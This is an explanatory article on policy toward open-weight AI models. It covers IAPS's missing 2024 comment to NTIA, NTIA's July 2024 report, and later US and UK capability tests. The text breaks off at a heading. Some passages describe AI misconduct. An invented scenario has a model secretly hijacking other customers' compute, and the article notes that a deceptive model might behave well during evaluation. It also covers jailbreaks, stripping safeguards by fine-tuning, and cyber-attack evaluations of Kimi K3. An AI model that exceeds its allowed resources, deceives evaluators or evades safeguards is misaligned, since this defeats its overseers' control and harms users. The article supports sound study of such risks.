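# The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's 2024 comment to NTIA on open-weight AI models

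## NTIA's inquiry and the IAPS filing, February to March 2024

In February 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Department of Commerce, asked the public how the government should treat powerful AI models whose weights anyone can download. Companies, universities and advocacy groups replied. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a nonprofit think tank that studies the risks of the most advanced AI systems, reportedly sent a comment in March on risk thresholds, staged release and monitoring after release. NTIA reported to the president in July.

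No public copy of that comment has been found, so its title, authors, length and recommendations are unknown. A list of responses to government consultations on the IAPS website has three entries, none of them to NTIA, but the list is incomplete. It also omits a response that IAPS is known to have sent to another agency in February 2024. *Compelling responses to NTIA’s AI Open Model Weights RFC*, the Open Source Initiative's survey of the comments by position, doesn't list IAPS either, but it covers only a selection. IAPS's views on open weights therefore have to be drawn from its other publications of 2023 and 2024.

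### Weights, safeguards and marginal risk

A model's weights are the numbers, set in training, that determine what it outputs for a given input. A developer that keeps the weights private lets people use the model only through a website or an application programming interface (API), which other software uses to send inputs and receive outputs. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so the public can download them and run or modify the model.

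Once a model's weights are released, nobody can take them back. A hosting site such as Hugging Face can delete the files, but people who already have them can pass copies on. NTIA's July report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), gives the example of Mixtral 8x7b, which Mistral AI released through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls. The developer also cannot see what people do with the model. This benefits a hospital, which can run the model on its own machines without sending patient data to anyone, but it also lets criminals use the model in private.

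Safeguards are also fragile, because anyone who holds a model's weights can undo its training to refuse dangerous requests. The usual method is fine-tuning, a further round of training on a modest set of new examples, which takes much less skill, money and computing power than building a model from scratch. Whoever does this can then share the altered model publicly. Users can also get around a closed model's safeguards, either by "jailbreaking" it with cleverly worded prompts or by fine-tuning it through an API, which some developers offer. But the developer of a closed model can at least fix the weakness or ban the user.

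Some forms of release fall between open and closed. With structured access, people use a model under the developer's control, so vetted researchers, for example, can examine it more closely than customers can. With staged release, the developer widens access step by step, leaving time for problems to appear before the next step. If the last step is publishing the weights, it is the only one the developer can't reverse.

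Much of the debate in 2024 was about marginal risk, the risk that open weights add beyond that of closed models and existing technology. Suppose a model gives accurate advice on growing a pathogen. Publishing its weights adds little danger if the same people can get the same help from a search engine or a closed model. It adds more if the closed model would have refused and its developer would have noticed the attempt.

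### The executive order and NTIA's questions

The inquiry began with Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023, and President Trump revoked in January 2025. In Section 4.6, Biden directed the Secretary of Commerce, acting through the head of NTIA and consulting the Secretary of State, to gather views from industry, academia and civil society. The Secretary was then to report to the president on the risks, benefits and appropriate regulation of "dual-use foundation models" with widely available weights.

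A model meets the order's definition if it satisfies all of these conditions:

- its developer trained it on broad data, generally with self-supervision (learning from raw data without human labels);
- it has at least tens of billions of parameters;
- it is applicable across a wide range of contexts;
- it performs, or someone could easily modify it to perform, at a high level on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety.

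The order gives three examples of such tasks: substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; powerful offensive hacking through automated discovery and exploitation of software flaws; and evading human control by deception. The words about easy modification matter for open weights because a model that refuses every dangerous request still counts if a user could easily remove the refusals. The size condition is harder to defend on grounds of risk, because a small model with the same abilities would fall outside the definition. NTIA told commenters that it also wanted to hear about small models like this.

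NTIA's *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights* was the request for comment (RFC), a federal agency's formal call for written public views. It bears the date February 20, 2024, and the docket number NTIA-2023-0009. NTIA set a deadline of March 27 and afterwards NTIA counted 332 written comments. (The Open Source Initiative gave the number as 362.)

The RFC has nine numbered questions, most with several parts. Some concern definitions, such as whether weights become "widely available" once 10,000 entities have them, once a million do, or only when they are openly published. NTIA also asked how long an open model usually takes to match a closed one, and whether that lag would change. Other questions asked how the risks of open weights compare with those of closed models and of other software, and how open weights benefit competition, research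 and safety.

NTIA asked whether anyone can regain control of weights already in circulation, how much that would cost, and how reliable it would be. It asked what role the government should play in setting risk metrics and in "supporting or restricting" the availability of weights, and whether hosting sites should refuse models that fail safety standards. It also asked how companies and governments might decide how widely available a given model should be.

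NTIA also asked a more specific question about thresholds. The executive order used a cutoff of 10<sup>26</sup> computational operations in building a model, and NTIA asked whether such a cutoff would remain a useful guide to risk, particularly for open weights. The RFC itself gave a reason for doubt, noting that fine-tuning and retraining were taking less and less computing power. A cutoff on the original training run doesn't account for improvements that other people make later with little computing power.

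### IAPS's published views

IAPS already had a slight connection to the RFC, which cites *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, a 2023 paper on the risks and benefits of open release and other ways to get the benefits. The Centre for the Governance of AI led the paper, and IAPS's page *Who should develop which AI evaluations?* lists it among the institute's work.

The filing closest to the missing comment in date and subject went to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), another agency with duties under the same executive order. On February 2, 2024, eighteen days before the date on NTIA's request, Ee, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2024) made seven recommendations in *Response to the NIST RFI on Auditing, Evaluating, and Red-Teaming AI Systems*, mainly about dual-use foundation models as the order defined them. They discussed testing and managing such models in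 general and did not propose a policy for open weights.

Ee and colleagues wanted NIST to recommend that developers keep incident response plans for dangerous capabilities in weapons, hacking and model autonomy, with thresholds for acting on the plans. Each developer would hold its own plan and share it with the relevant agencies. NIST would work with developers toward common practice, because existing company policies, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, used different methods and definitions and were hard to compare. The filing gives no figure at which a capability becomes too dangerous. They also argued that evaluation guidelines should specify the outcome to test for, such as whether a model helps someone develop or obtain a weapon, and leave the testing method open, since methods go out of date quickly.

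An earlier paper, *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, September 2023), explains how a threshold would work in practice. It starts from the premise that testing before release will miss things, because test methods are immature, some dangers appear only when a model interacts with other systems, and a deceptive model might behave well during evaluation. Users also keep finding ways to get more out of a model after its release, for example by connecting it to outside tools. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), another IAPS paper, makes the same argument for watching models after deployment.

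O'Brien and colleagues propose "deployment corrections" as a remedy. A developer can block particular users, limit how often people call the model, filter its outputs, remove features, prohibit certain uses, or shut the model down. The developer would choose the triggers for these responses in advance by threat modeling, which means working out step by step how the model could contribute to a catastrophe. They advise a low threshold for mild responses such as filtering and a high one for drastic ones such as shutdown. Triggers that are too sensitive lead staff to stop taking alarms seriously and interrupt customers' service needlessly, but the developer may miss a real catastrophe if the triggers are too lax.

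They offer one numerical trigger, in an invented scenario. A user asks a model for a universal antiviral drug. To get more computing power for the task, the model secretly replaces other customers' requests with its own, and customers start marking answers as unsatisfactory. When the rate reaches 3%, an automatic limit suspends the service for all but a short list of essential users, and the security team later shuts the model down completely. The 3% figure is illustrative, and they leave where to set real triggers to further research.

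In this account, monitoring is mainly the developer's responsibility. A 24-hour security team would review usage logs, collect outside reports of misuse, and alert managers and government agencies. The account acknowledges that this is hard to do well, because there is a lot of data and a patient attacker can space out suspicious actions so that no single one stands out.

All of this assumes that the developer still controls access. O'Brien and colleagues said their framework does not cover open-source models such as Llama-2, for which the restrictions are "largely unenforceable". Their first recommendation was therefore that developers should maintain control over access to their models, and that policymakers should explore whether they could require such control for high-risk models. This falls well short of a call for a ban. They did not know whether regulation could impose the requirement,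 and called this a high-priority research question. They also acknowledged good reasons for giving outsiders more than superficial access, and suggested looking for alternatives to open release that would keep some of its benefits.

Another of their scenarios describes how open weights could undermine other developers' safeguards. Someone leaks the weights of a capable model, and users use it to devise attacks on the filters of a stronger, closed model. The closed model's developer cannot patch the filters fast enough and withdraws the model. The scenario is fiction, but NTIA cited a relevant experiment in the RFC. In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues found strings of text that made models produce objectionable content, and the strings often worked on closed models too.

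The appendix to *Deployment corrections* proposes a partial remedy for when a model's weights are already out, which is to enlist cloud providers. Running a large model for many users takes a great many chips, and most of those are in cloud providers' data centers. A provider could check the identity of unusually large customers (the paper's example is a new user renting more than 1,000 chips for three months), help investigators trace a harmful deployment, and shut it down. This proposal comes closer than anything else IAPS wrote in the period to answering NTIA's question about regaining control. It is least useful against small models and light use, because people can handle those on their own hardware. NTIA drew a similar distinction when it discussed takedown requests. *Deployment corrections* lists keeping the weights closed and secure as the more effective course.

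O'Brien and colleagues mention staged release only in passing, as one of the filters that a dangerous model might slip through, and do not say what evidence should permit the next stage. The NIST filing covers structured access in more detail. Ee and colleagues wanted outside evaluators to have "research APIs" with features that ordinary customers lack, such as fine-tuning and access to related models, and enough security to keep the weights from leaking. The evaluators would also need independence from the developer, specialist knowledge, and enough time and money. As a rough guide to time, Ee and colleagues noted that GPT-4 went through six months of evaluation before its release.

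Another recommendation in the NIST filing bears on open weights, although the filing does not present it that way. It calls for developers to address safety early, for instance by removing research on enhancing pathogens from the training data. This protection should hold up better than a filter once the weights are downloaded, because fine-tuning cannot easily bring out knowledge the model never acquired. A determined user could still supply the missing material.

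IAPS also recommended realistic exercises in which experts play attackers, with a control group. These would follow a RAND study in which fourteen teams of three planned biological attacks, some with a language model and the internet and others with the internet alone. This design measures how much risk a language model adds to existing technology, which is one of the two parts of marginal risk. Measuring the other part, how much risk open weights add to a closed model, would require another group using a model stripped of its safeguards.

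In the filing, IAPS also advised NIST to define the various exercises called "red-teaming", give guidance on threat modeling, and recommend several layers of defense that would not all fail from the same cause. Later in 2024, IAPS again urged attention to a model's whole life cycle, from assessment before training to analysis after an incident, in its response to draft guidance from the US AI Safety Institute.

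### The other commenters

NTIA heard from people who wanted to keep some weights private and from people who wanted no restrictions. The Center for AI Policy, which has no connection with IAPS despite the similar name, was in the first group. In its *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024), it asked for better methods of forecasting when highly capable AI might arrive and for measures to prevent the weights of high-risk models from becoming widely available.

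The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risk from AI, gave a reason for caution even about models that look safe. MIRI (2024) quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who had called predicting a model's capabilities before training a "fun guessing game". New prompting techniques, fine-tuning and added software can then raise a model's abilities further, in ways that are hard to predict. A developer might therefore publish weights it believed were harmless, learn a year later that they were not, and be unable to withdraw them. O'Brien and colleagues had made a similar point about danger emerging after release.

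The argument strongly supports testing with a margin of safety. To justify restriction, it would also need an account of which models are dangerous enough to worry about. Every release of weights is irreversible and nobody can foresee every improvement to any model, so without that account the argument would count against publishing any model's weights.

Researchers at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI and at Princeton reported a review of studies in seven areas of risk (Stanford HAI, 2024). In six areas, the studies gave no persuasive evidence of marginal risk because they omitted necessary steps, such as examining what existing technology already makes possible or how defenses would adapt. The exception was child sexual abuse material, where a 2023 analysis by Thiel and colleagues was complete and did show a marginal risk from open models. The researchers urged policymakers to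 consider marginal risk when making rules. Because their finding concerns the quality of the studies, it leaves open whether better studies would find a risk. The studies could also provide little evidence about models that did not yet exist.

The Center for Data Innovation (2024), a think tank, opposed any restrictions. It compared open models with encryption, which also has civilian and military uses, and argued that restrictions would slow innovation and weaken American competitiveness without reducing the risk. According to the Open Source Initiative, the software company Databricks similarly argued that developers should be free to publish weights even for the most capable models. The Future Society, another nonprofit, wanted the government to set risk categories and thresholds with matching safeguards, but warned that overly strict policy could concentrate the market.

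*Recommendations to the US Department of Commerce (NTIA)* (2024) is the comment of March 27 from the AI Policy and Governance Working Group, which belongs to the Institute for Advanced Study (IAS). The initials are easy to mistake for IAPS, but this is not the missing IAPS comment.

Judged only by its 2023 publication, IAPS would be closer to the Center for AI Policy than to the Center for Data Innovation, but with more doubt about whether a legal requirement was workable. NTIA concluded in July that the evidence did not justify restrictions at that time but did not rule out future ones.

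How risky it is to wait for better evidence depends partly on how far open models lag behind closed ones. In *Response to NTIA Request for Comment*, Caleb Withers (2024) of the Center for a New American Security, a defense think tank, suggested that rising costs and growing secrecy might lengthen this lag. If so, the government would have more time to notice a dangerous capability in a closed model, whose developer can still restrict it, before anyone could download an equally capable model.

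## NTIA's July 2024 report compared with the filing

NTIA's report, published on July 30, 2024, found too little evidence to conclude either that the government should restrict open-weight models or that it never should. NTIA therefore recommended leaving the weights of dual-use foundation models unrestricted for now, monitoring for signs of growing risk, and keeping the option of restricting some classes of model later. One of its reasons for not restricting them now was that a ban would prevent much of the research that could show whether a ban was justified.

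NTIA's publicity was more favorable to open weights than its report. In a fact sheet issued the same day, NTIA (2024) presented its recommendations as support for making the key components of powerful models widely available. In the report, NTIA wrote that models were changing too fast for anyone to conclude whether the marginal risks of open weights outweighed the benefits overall.

No copy of the IAPS comment has turned up, so nobody can say where NTIA agreed with it. Other commenters' words are on record, many in NTIA's notes, and they show where NTIA stood in the debate. IAPS's other papers also help on some points.

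### What counts as a marginal risk

Commenters widely supported marginal risk, the measure that Stanford HAI urged policymakers to use. Trivedi and Meysenburg (2024), in *Comments of New America's Open Technology Institute*, wanted agencies to replace "vague discussions" of risk with precise study of what open models add. The AI Policy and Governance Working Group wanted agencies to assess marginal risk when they buy AI systems, too.

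NTIA adopted the idea and made it stricter. A risk counts as marginal in its report only if it meets three conditions:

- Dual-use foundation models with open weights pose more of the risk than those with closed weights.
- Dual-use foundation models pose more of it than other technologies do, and more than AI models outside the definition, such as those with fewer than 10 billion parameters.
- The risk comes from future releases, over and above the open weights already in circulation.

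The condition about future releases exists because nobody can recall weights once they are published. A rule against publishing weights works best on models that haven't been released yet, so NTIA wanted to know how much more dangerous those would be than the models people already had. It applied this condition mainly to policies that restrict weights.

A problem with the condition is that every release raises the baseline for the next one. Suppose developers publish five models in a row, each slightly more useful to a weapon maker than the last. No single release adds much risk, but the fifth model may be far more dangerous than anything available before the first. NTIA warned that the existence of unsafe systems doesn't make it wise to distribute another equally unsafe one, but its test has no way to count the accumulated increase.

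The size limit causes a different problem. NTIA found that open models had increased the risk of AI-generated child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images, compared with closed models and existing technology. Yet one of the main models involved, Stable Diffusion 1.5, has 860 million parameters, and in mid-2024 no open text-to-image model had more than 10 billion. On a strict reading, the clearest marginal risk in the report therefore fails NTIA's own test. NTIA acknowledged that it was extrapolating from models outside its remit, and that restricting large models would do nothing about this harm.

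NTIA judged that no model available in mid-2024, open or closed, gave more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than the internet did, though it said in a note that AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, might be an exception. It also noted that removing the safety training from Llama 2-Chat 13B, an open model from Meta, cost less than $200. On this view, safeguards were easy to remove, but removing them did not yet make a model much more useful for building weapons. The next release could change that, which is why so much of the report is about monitoring.

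### Collecting evidence, evaluating it and acting

NTIA's plan for gathering evidence relied heavily on closed models. The best closed models were ahead of the best open ones, and NTIA expected open models to reach similar capabilities within months or years. A dangerous ability in a closed model would therefore be an early sign that open models might later have it too. NTIA wanted the government to encourage audits of leading closed models by independent experts or the government, and to require these audits where it had the authority. The US AI Safety Institute, then part of NIST, was already planning tests of leading models before and after deployment.

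NTIA also wanted criteria for deciding which dual-use models should be tested before anyone publishes their weights, and it wanted the results made public where possible. It proposed no automatic consequence for a bad result. The government would also do its own research and fund outside research, including research on reducing the risks.

An agency would use all this evidence to track a portfolio of risks, including unlikely ones. For each risk, it would keep one or more indicators, a threshold for each indicator, and a list of possible responses. Some indicators would be technical, such as how well AI agents can act on the outside world. Others would be social, such as how easily people can buy materials that become dangerous when combined with AI. Reaching a threshold would oblige the government only to consider intervening.

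NTIA wanted the government, when evaluating the evidence, to measure the "policymaking runway", its term for the time between a capability's appearance in leading closed models and in open ones. NTIA did not measure this itself, but its notes collect widely varying estimates from commenters in 2024. The Center for AI Policy put the lag at about a year and a half, based on benchmark scores. Unlearn.AI said six months to a year. Stability AI, which develops open models, thought the lag was shrinking. By its count, an open model took about 28 months to approach OpenAI's GPT-2, but Llama 2-70B rivaled GPT-3.5 after eight. Meta said that no general estimate was possible. Withers thought the lag might grow.

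The government would also need better ways to identify which models to monitor. NTIA regarded parameter counts and training computation as only a rough first filter, because algorithms keep improving. Llama 3 8B has 8 billion parameters and falls outside the executive order's definition, but it beat Llama 2 70B, which meets the definition, on several benchmarks. NTIA listed ten factors to consider, including a model's training data, the range of tasks it can do, how many people use it and how it performs in tests.

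If a risk crossed its threshold, the government could act on the model or on something else. The most drastic measure would bar a developer from distributing a model, even through an API. A milder one would allow public access only to versions that the developer hosts. The government could also order hosting sites not to carry restricted weights. NTIA wanted both "significant evidence of risk" and marginal risks that substantially outweighed the benefits before the government took any of these measures.

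In many cases NTIA expected measures further downstream to work better. It mentioned controls on physical materials, better filters for fraudulent email, and limits on access to datasets about weapons. These measures can still help after the weights are public, an advantage NTIA did not stress.

An appendix examines the risk that AI lets more people, in smaller teams, build a weapon. An agency would ask how much training someone needs to build it with a model's help, and where that person can get the materials. It would use the answers to find a box in a grid. In this version of the grid, "models" means restricting open weights and access to closed models, for specific classes of model. "Materials" means restricting particular materials, and "fine-tuning" means security controls on fine-tuning closed models through an API with data such as biological data.

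| Where the materials come from | Average person | Bachelor's degree or hobbyist | Master's degree | Doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local store or internet search | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Materials or fine-tuning |
| Specialty supplier, no legal restrictions | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models or materials | Materials |
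| Specialty supplier, light regulation | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models or materials | Do nothing |
| Specialty supplier, heavy regulation | Models | Models | Do nothing | Do nothing |

Restricting models is an option in eleven of the sixteen boxes. It is the only option in two of those, where an amateur could build the weapon and the law already controls the materials tightly. It never appears in the doctorate column, presumably because people with doctorates are few and depend less on a model.

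The grid leaves out the comparison at the center of NTIA's marginal-risk test. It records what a person can do with AI, regardless of whether the AI is open or closed. If a closed model and an open one would both enable an average person to obtain the same weapon, the result in the grid is the same for both, and what the open weights add would have to be assessed separately. NTIA offered the template only to show how a decision might be made. It said that it was not proposing these thresholds or responses, and that subject experts should maintain the real ones.

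### Thresholds, staged release and monitoring

NTIA called for thresholds but did not set any. Its plan gave that job to the government, as The Future Society had asked. IAPS's filing to NIST also called for thresholds without setting any, but it left them to developers. Government thresholds suit open-weight models better, because developers give up control of a model when they release its weights.

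There were good reasons not to name a level in 2024. Testing methods were immature, and NTIA wanted each threshold to reflect the benefits of open models and the legal difficulty of enforcing a restriction. But a threshold is most useful if officials set it before a dangerous model exists. If they wait, they will be arguing about a particular company's product.

The report lists mandatory staged release as one form that a restriction might take. It cites the commenter Anthony Barrett, who argued that developers planning to publish weights should first offer the model under secure or structured access. They should then publish the weights only if no substantial harm has emerged over a sufficient period and they are confident that they can manage the risks. NTIA neither required this nor recommended it as a general practice. The part of Barrett's comment that NTIA quoted does not specify how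 long a "sufficient" period is, and neither does NTIA.

NTIA discusses arguments for and against restrictions in general, and mandatory staging would be a mild form of restriction. One argument in favor is that restrictions could keep malicious users from adapting a model for harm, especially a model trained on biological data. Another is that they could stop rival states from building on American models and so getting around US controls on chip exports.

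NTIA also weighed the drawbacks of restricting open weights, including the loss of outside scrutiny and of research on safety and bias. Investment and talent might move to countries with looser rules, and developers elsewhere might publish equally capable models anyway. Some commenters argued that the First Amendment protects the publication of weights as speech. The R Street Institute, a pro-market group, warned that burdensome rules could make the United States lose its lead in advanced computing and so weaken its security.

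How much research a restriction would prevent depends partly on whether structured access can replace the weights. The RAND Corporation told NTIA that structured access could provide many of the same benefits with less risk, and Barrett said much the same about independent evaluation. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, pointed out that many academic researchers who build models lack the time, money and equipment to run an API. Structured access is therefore a better substitute when the developer is a large company than when it is a university laboratory. NTIA accepted that narrowly targeted restrictions might have smaller drawbacks than broad ones, but it did not compare the drawbacks of a temporary stage with those of a permanent ban.

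IAPS's *Deployment corrections* and NTIA's plan involve different kinds of monitoring. *Deployment corrections* is about a developer monitoring how people use a model it has released. Developers can't do this with open weights, so NTIA's plan is for the government to monitor how capabilities are developing across all models.

OpenAI and Microsoft had disrupted state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. OpenAI's comment said this would have been impossible if the hackers had been able to run the models themselves. NTIA concluded from the same episode that adversaries may use closed models even when open ones are available. Both readings are fair. The case shows that closed access helps a developer catch attackers, but it provides little evidence of how much more harm open weights would have allowed.

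The Center for AI Policy agreed with NTIA that the government should monitor the field more closely, but wanted high-risk weights restricted in the meantime. NTIA admitted that the government lacked the capacity to monitor many of these risks or respond to them effectively. A favorable commentary in Tech Policy Press described the report as a concrete call to invest in that capacity soon.

None of this shows that IAPS influenced the report. NTIA names dozens of commenters in the text and its 286 notes, but not IAPS. That doesn't prove that NTIA ignored the IAPS comment, because many others go unmentioned too. The one indirect link is that three notes cite *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, a 2023 paper that IAPS lists among its work. They cite it on how easily people can strip safeguards from open models and how attacks developed on one model can work on others. NTIA used the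 paper to describe risks, and cited other sources for some of the same points. Even if the missing comment closely matched the report, that would be weak evidence of influence, because thresholds and monitoring were common proposals by then.

### Whether the evidence would come in time

NTIA conceded the main objection to its plan, which is that evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might arrive only after a model with the dangerous capability is out, because most research examines already released models. NTIA said this could happen with closed or open models. If the capability appears first in a closed model, the government has some time to act before open models catch up.

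That time could run out, as in this hypothetical case. In January, testers find that a closed model gives novices real help in producing a pathogen. In October, a developer publishes an open-weight model that can do the same. The government needs fifteen months to evaluate the danger and make a rule, so the rule takes effect the following April, after people have been downloading the weights for six months. The rule may keep more capable models off the internet, but it can't remove the copies already made.

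For a rule to arrive in time, the government must respond in less time than the lag between closed and open models plus any warning before the closed model appears. If the response takes fifteen months, the Center for AI Policy's estimate of the lag would give the government about three months to spare, while Unlearn.AI's estimate would make the rule three to nine months late. The success of NTIA's plan could therefore depend on the length of the lag, which nobody had measured well.

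The early sign may also be missing in biological design, where there may be no closed model to provide it. CSET told NTIA that most biological design tools, which help scientists design molecules and organisms, were open models from academic laboratories. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security described Evo, an open model that works with DNA, RNA and proteins. Less than a month after its release, someone had fine-tuned it on data about the protein shells of a class of viruses that infect humans. These viruses are used in gene therapy, and the fine-tuning was not an attack, but it shows how quickly users can add abilities that a developer left out. Evo has 7 billion parameters, so it would also fall below the executive order's size limit.

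The reply to the objection is that restricting early also does harm, and the harm begins immediately. Small companies would lose models they can adapt without paying a larger competitor, and researchers would lose access to the weights they study. The government would lose evidence, because outsiders would have fewer models to test. Databricks, like the Center for Data Innovation, opposed restrictions. It said the biggest risks it saw were those of prohibition itself.

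This reply is a strong argument against a broad ban, because few models in 2024 appeared dangerous and a ban would have sacrificed the benefits of all of them. It is a weaker argument against briefly delaying the release of a small class of models, such as those trained on data about pathogens. Vetted researchers could still study those models under structured access, and the government could lift the delay if tests found nothing dangerous, whereas no one can reverse a release. The class would be hard to define before the evidence is available, so NTIA's warning about badly scoped restrictions still applies.

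The Johns Hopkins center took a position between these. It wanted the government to prepare export controls on models for use if needed, but did not ask for the controls themselves in 2024. NTIA also wanted the government to stay ready to act, but said little about legal authority beyond noting that existing export law or a new act of Congress might provide it. Settling that question in advance would let the government respond faster. In the invented example, the government would have to finish more than six months of the work beforehand for the rule to take effect before the weights were released.

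## What the government did with NTIA's monitoring plan

The government has carried out parts of NTIA's plan under other names, but no agency has taken on all of it. Federal testers now measure what some open-weight models can do, and a 2026 executive order created a classified capability threshold. But the government has not published indicators or thresholds for open-weight models, and the review process based on the classified threshold excludes them. Congress has not passed a law requiring developers to get approval before publishing weights.

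### From the Biden order to the AI Action Plan

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025. NTIA had already delivered the report that the order required, so the revocation cancelled no unfinished work on open weights. There was also little to make anyone act on the report. Its *Recommendations* chapter, which contains the monitoring plan, assigns most tasks to "the federal government" without naming a responsible agency or setting a deadline.

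The revocation did more harm to evidence collection. The order had required the Commerce Department to make developers report on how they trained and tested their largest models. In September 2024, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, proposed a rule requiring these reports every quarter. BIS had not finalized the rule when Trump revoked the order. The reports would have given the government early information about closed models, which NTIA wanted to use to anticipate what open models would soon be able to do.

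IAPS's *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* asked BIS to let company staff and outsiders report voluntarily, and to develop reporting standards with a wide range of groups. IAPS also wanted BIS to share safety information with other bodies under clear criteria, and perhaps to become a clearinghouse that sorts reports and passes them on. Finally, it recommended reports between the quarterly ones, so that BIS would hear about sudden breakthroughs. This last recommendation matters most for open-weight models, because a quarterly report can reach the government almost three months after a discovery, and by 2026 some open models were only four months behind closed ones.

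In July 2025 the Trump administration published America's AI Action Plan, which left the choice between open and closed release to developers and called on the government to create a supportive environment for open models. One strategic reason was that open models used worldwide could become global standards. The plan also assigned NTIA to help persuade small and medium-sized businesses to adopt open models. NTIA had recommended that the government support openness while monitoring the risks, and the administration kept the recommendation to support openness.

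IAPS describes its response to the Action Plan consultation as being about building trust in American AI, denying advantages to adversaries and preparing to adapt as the technology changes. None of the summaries on its list of consultation responses mentions open weights, so they don't show whether IAPS still wanted developers to keep control of high-risk models, as O'Brien and colleagues had wanted in 2023.

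### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

NTIA had counted on the US AI Safety Institute to test leading models. In June 2025 the Commerce Department turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), still part of NIST. The testing continued, with more emphasis on national security and foreign models. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, describes voluntary agreements under which CAISI tests major developers' models before release for risks such as hacking and biological weapons. NTIA had wanted a wider set of indicators, which could include racial bias and a model's tendency to make things up.

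A future Commerce secretary could also reorganize CAISI again, because Congress has not written the center into law. A draft bill described by DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, would do that and give the center a director to oversee evaluations of American and competing systems.

In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of three models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, against four American ones: GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4. The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost all 19 benchmarks. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Because anyone who has a model's weights can remove its safeguards, the marginal risk depends more on what the model can do once it complies.

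CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) addressed that question directly in July 2026 with a joint test of Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. Moonshot had released the model on July 16 and planned to publish its weights by July 27. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on July 23.

The testers used two tasks. ExploitBench has 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model must turn each flaw into a working attack, and it gets credit for stages along the way, from crashing the program to running arbitrary code on the target. The other task, "The Last Ones", is a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines. It would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The table combines the agencies' results with the more precise ExploitBench averages that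 The Decoder, a news site, reported.

| | ExploitBench score | Tasks where the model could run any code (of 41) | Average step reached in the network attack (of 32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 32.2% | 0 | 17 |
| GLM-5.2, the best earlier open model | 24.4% | – | 11 |
| Leading US closed models (average) | 76.2% | 20 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. Four closed models had done so before, the best in six or seven attempts out of ten. The network had no active defenders and contained a deliberate path for the attacker, so UK AISI and CAISI concluded only that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended systems on its own once given access. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public versions still have them.

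The result is mixed under NTIA's definition of marginal risk. Kimi K3 was much weaker than the best closed models, although a criminal might prefer it because it doesn't refuse. It was clearly stronger than the open-weight models already available. NTIA's plan would have settled the matter by comparing the scores with a threshold, but the assessment doesn't include one, so it doesn't establish whether step 17 is too far. TechInformed, a technology news site, reported that Moonshot later released the weights under a custom license.

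### A lag of four to seven months

NTIA had also asked the government to measure the "policymaking runway" between closed and open models. The newest measurement, published by UK AISI in July 2026, covers only hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that open models lagged closed ones by four to seven months. The institute had previously found a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

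UK AISI compares each open model with the older closed model it matches. It gave the models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and ran them on simulated networks. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. In the longer network attacks, it was closer to Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a closed model five months older on the short tasks, but on the simulated network "The Last Ones" it did worse than a closed model seven months older that had not been among the best at hacking. Open models may therefore be further behind at carrying out long attacks alone. UK AISI gives this result less weight because it tested fewer networks than short tasks.

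The open models were also cheaper. A full run of the network attack cost about $85 with either Claude model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For the price of one run with Claude, an attacker could run DeepSeek about seventy times, which makes up for some of the difference in ability if a single success is enough.

UK AISI did not tune the open models for their best performance, so the true lag may be slightly shorter than this figure. The lag could also soon change. In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability the institute had ever seen, and it doesn't know whether open models will repeat them. Kimi K3 was still far behind the leading closed models in July, so the lag may have grown again.

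CAISI has begun to measure something similar. Its assessment of Kimi K3 charts the hacking ability of the best American and Chinese models over time. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says there is a "huge overlap" between the best open models and the best Chinese ones. The chart is therefore a rough guide to how far open models lag behind closed ones, but it could miss an American open model that caught up.

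A lag this short is a serious problem for a plan that relies on closed models for warning. In the hypothetical example, where a government needs fifteen months to make a rule, the rule would now arrive eight to eleven months late. The real response in 2026 was faster, but it still took about four months, most of the lag, to produce a voluntary framework. The jump in hacking ability came in April, Trump signed an executive order about it on June 2, and the White House finished the resulting framework in August.

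Defenders can make better use of a few months than rule-makers can. UK AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to prepare, and the June order directed agencies to form a clearinghouse with industry to find software flaws and distribute patches. NTIA expected this kind of downstream measure to work best in many cases. A patch works whether the attacker uses an open model or a closed one. No equivalent patch exists for a pathogen, and UK AISI did not measure the lag in biology.

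### A classified threshold and a public one

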